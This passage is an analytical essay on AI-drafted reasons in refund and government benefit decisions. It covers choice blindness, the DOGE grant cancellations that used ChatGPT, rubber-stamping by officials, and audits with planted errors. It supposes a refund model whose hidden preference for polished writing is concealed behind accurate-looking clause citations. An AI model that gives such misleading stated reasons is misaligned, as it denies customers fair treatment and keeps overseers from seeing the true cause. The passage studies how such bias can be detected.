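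With black-and-white faces, which are closer to the original study, participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported. Memory and guesswork affect such figures, and people may behave differently when a live experimenter performs the trick. Still, the study is good evidence that choice blindness is less common than the early results suggested.

These findings give more reason to trust people's self-knowledge than to trust the reasons they state. Of the ten people in the colour experiment who never mentioned a swap, eight said they had given reasons for pictures they had not chosen. An official who knows the real reason but writes down another misleads the reader just as much as one who is mistaken about it. But the participants had little at stake and no rules to apply, so the experiments can't show how often officials misstate their reasons.

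### One pattern in thousands of cases

Human error of this kind does little to excuse a model's hidden preference. Among a hundred employees handling refunds, one may prefer polished messages and another friendly ones, so some of their biases will cancel out, and a customer who appeals will usually reach someone new. If one model decides every case, its preference affects them all, and an appeal to the same model is likely to be affected by the same preference. With the gap in the invented audit of clause 4.8, 100,000 customers who wrote casually would receive about 2,400 fewer refunds than if they had written formally.

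Employees can share a prejudice too, as the résumé experiments suggest, so the difference is one of degree. But models are much easier to test. An employee who gets the same request twice in different words may remember her first answer, while the shop can run a model on both versions as often as it likes. A paired-case test can show a systematic preference, though it can't explain why a particular customer was refused.

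Investigators can sometimes establish a human motive as well. The government first gave McMahon's court 27 documents as its record of the grant decisions, and she found no explanation in them of how anyone had selected the grants. When she issued a temporary order in 2025, the evidence did not mention ChatGPT. Spreadsheets, emails and sworn testimony that emerged later contained hundreds of ChatGPT's reasons for flagging grants. Courts are usually reluctant to question officials about their thinking, as in *Morgan*, so many other motives probably stay hidden even though investigators might have been able to establish them.

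The practical argument's claim about minds therefore doesn't hold for patterns of decisions, but the argument is still strong for a single decision. If the shop has one disputed refusal and no sign of a wider problem, examining the clause and the label will probably be more useful than speculating about the model.

### Must a person have considered the case?

Pasquale argues that support from the rules and facts is not enough. He thinks many official decisions need a person who has understood the arguments and can explain why they failed. A model can imitate the words of that explanation, but he argues that it has no experience of what a refusal might do to someone's life. On this view, people who lose a benefit are owed attention as well as a correct answer, and even a flawless generated notice doesn't give them that attention.

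He finds legal support in *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a proposed bridge to land that First Nations women considered sacred. A statute required the minister to consider people's submissions, but the minister relied on a summary. The judges held that he had to know what the submissions said and form his own view of them. If a summary by staff can't replace the minister's own consideration, one written by a model presumably can't either.

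Pasquale exempts decisions that are both simple and low in stakes from this. He accepts a camera's record of a car passing a red light as reason enough for a ticket, and he would let a computer issue fishing licences if people can appeal to a human. A refusal under clause 4.6 would probably qualify. A goodwill decision under 4.8 has low stakes, but it isn't simple.

Pasquale's requirement would be impossible to enforce if nobody could check what an official was thinking, so he also has to reject that premise. He admits that it may be very hard to tell afterwards whether an official considered the losing side's arguments, and that a minister can't be expected to read every page when a case has more than 700 pages of submissions. The requirement looks more workable as a rule about conduct. In *Tickner*, the judges could tell that the minister had relied on a summary without reconstructing his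 thoughts.

Pasquale and Malgieri (2024), in *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*, consider a system that might be used for American disability benefits. It would score each claim by its similarity to past successful claims, and a chatbot would then write reasons for the result. Pasquale and Malgieri oppose using those reasons in benefit decisions, even without bias or factual errors, because reasons written afterwards to fit an outcome mislead people about how the agency reached it. Judges can also change their minds while writing reasons, and a ready-made draft takes away that opportunity.

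Pasquale and Malgieri would let a system that scores claims approve urgent ones without written reasons, but never refuse a claim that has passed a low threshold of plausibility. The case for quick approvals is strong. In one group of about 1.04 million applicants, 36% succeeded at first and 59% in the end, so more than 200,000 people probably waited for money the agency later agreed they were due. But faster payment is itself a benefit. If the scores favoured claims written in a certain style, other people in equal need would wait longer and could reasonably ask why, and Pasquale and Malgieri would have to explain why those people are not owed an answer.

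Their objection is strongest against the design they describe, in which the reasons are written too late to affect the score. Under enforced binding, the reasons do affect the decision, because the clause limits what the agency can do. But enforced binding doesn't mean that a person has considered the claimant's case.

*The Case Against Explainability* argues that legal reasons serve two purposes besides improving decisions and providing due process. They acknowledge both sides as people capable of reasoning, and they strengthen the decider's authority. The paper argues that machine explanations do well only at strengthening authority. It cites research in which people complied more readily with a computer's request when the request included an empty justification.

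Much of the paper concerns technical explanations that few people can read, such as charts of the factors in a model's prediction. A clause and a date are far easier to use in an appeal, so the due-process objection has less force against the refund notice than the warning about authority does. A numbered clause looks official, and a customer who trusts it may not try to check the support behind it. This undermines the premise that people can check the support.

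### Officials who only sign

A middle position allows an official to adopt reasons that a model has drafted. A planning officer might receive a draft refusing a building permit because the house would stand too close to its neighbour. If she checks the plans and the rule and agrees, the reasons become her own, and the model has only saved her time. If she signs without checking, the draft doesn't meet the duty to give reasons, because nobody has decided on the stated grounds.

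This position is compatible with much of the argument for "yes", since it doesn't require the public to understand how the model works. But it is incompatible with the claim that nobody can check a mind, because it requires distinguishing an officer who adopted the reasons from one who only signed them.

The cancelled humanities grants show that a signature can mislead readers about who made a decision. DOGE staff drafted the notices and typed the signature of Michael McDonald, the endowment's acting chairman. He didn't know that ChatGPT had supplied reasons for the cancellations. DOGE overruled his objection that some of those reasons identified no connection to DEI, and under oath he disagreed with several of the classifications.

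In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, Ascher and Lewis examine rubber-stamping in federal rulemaking. A DOGE plan to repeal half of all federal regulations allowed a person 12 minutes to review each AI-generated proposal. Ascher and Lewis argue that an agency working this way would probably fail in its duty to deliberate. If the model had merely written a defence of a decision the agency had already made, a court might also find the agency's reasons "contrived", as in the census case. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports a similar warning from former federal officials.

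Ascher and Lewis would also require an agency to explain how it chose, instructed and tested its model, as agencies already do for mathematical models. This would move part of the inquiry from the official's thoughts to records that outsiders can examine. They call their analysis provisional and accept that agencies may never use AI with so little supervision. They argue that a supported outcome isn't always legally sufficient, but they don't read the law as requiring a person to write every sentence, and they leave open how much human work is enough.

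The legal scholar Adam Samaha, whom Pasquale cites, argues that rubber-stamping can produce good decisions with tolerable drawbacks when officials have too much work. An employee who quickly approves routine refusals under 4.6 has more time for difficult requests under 4.8. Samaha has considered auditing officials for thoughtfulness, but he doubts that anyone can easily define or verify a rubber stamp.

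Planted errors would help with the verification. Suppose an employee reviews 1,000 drafts each month, and the shop adds 40 that cite the wrong clause, making sure none of the 40 reaches a customer. If she approves 34 of them, her signature is weak evidence that a draft cites the right clause. Telling reviewers that some drafts contain deliberate errors may also make them read more carefully. The test measures whether reviewers catch mistakes, which is easier to establish than whether they gave each customer the attention Pasquale has in mind.

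### Which decisions need the true cause?

The argument for "yes" is most persuasive when the rules require one outcome. It gets weaker as the decider has more to choose.

| Decision | Example | How much the cause matters |
|---|---|---|
| The rules require one outcome, and nobody disputes the facts | The item was a final sale, and the customer has no right to a refund | Little to this customer |
| The rules require one outcome, but someone must first settle a fact or a vague term | The customer says she reported the fault by phone, and there is no record of the call | A great deal when deciding whether to believe her |
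| The rules permit several outcomes | The shop may make a goodwill refund under 4.8 | A great deal |
| Someone alleges discrimination | The shop enforces the final-sale rule against some customers and waives it for others | It may decide the case |

Suppose the item was not a final sale, and it is disputed whether the customer phoned on day 12 to report a fault. Clause 4.3 gives her a right to a refund if she did, and clause 4.2 rules it out if she didn't. The rules leave no discretion, but the model still has to decide whether she phoned, and it may reject her account because her writing is unpolished. The notice would then state that she had not reported a fault in time and cite 4.2, and the reader would see nothing wrong.

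Discrimination can matter even when the rule is clear and the facts are not in doubt. A customer who bought a final-sale item has no right to a refund under clause 4.6, but she has a serious complaint if the shop regularly ignores that clause for customers of another race. The notice refusing her refund is accurate, and she can prove her case only by looking at how the shop treated other customers.

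The type of decision also affects what the shop should do when it discovers that a decision had the wrong cause. If its agent refused final-sale customers because of the 41 days, those refusals can stand, but the shop should correct the agent and look for customers who were wrongly denied refunds for the same reason. If writing style affected goodwill decisions, the shop can't tell which requests were refused because of it, so it would have to reconsider every refused request from the disadvantaged group, using a process it has tested for the same bias.
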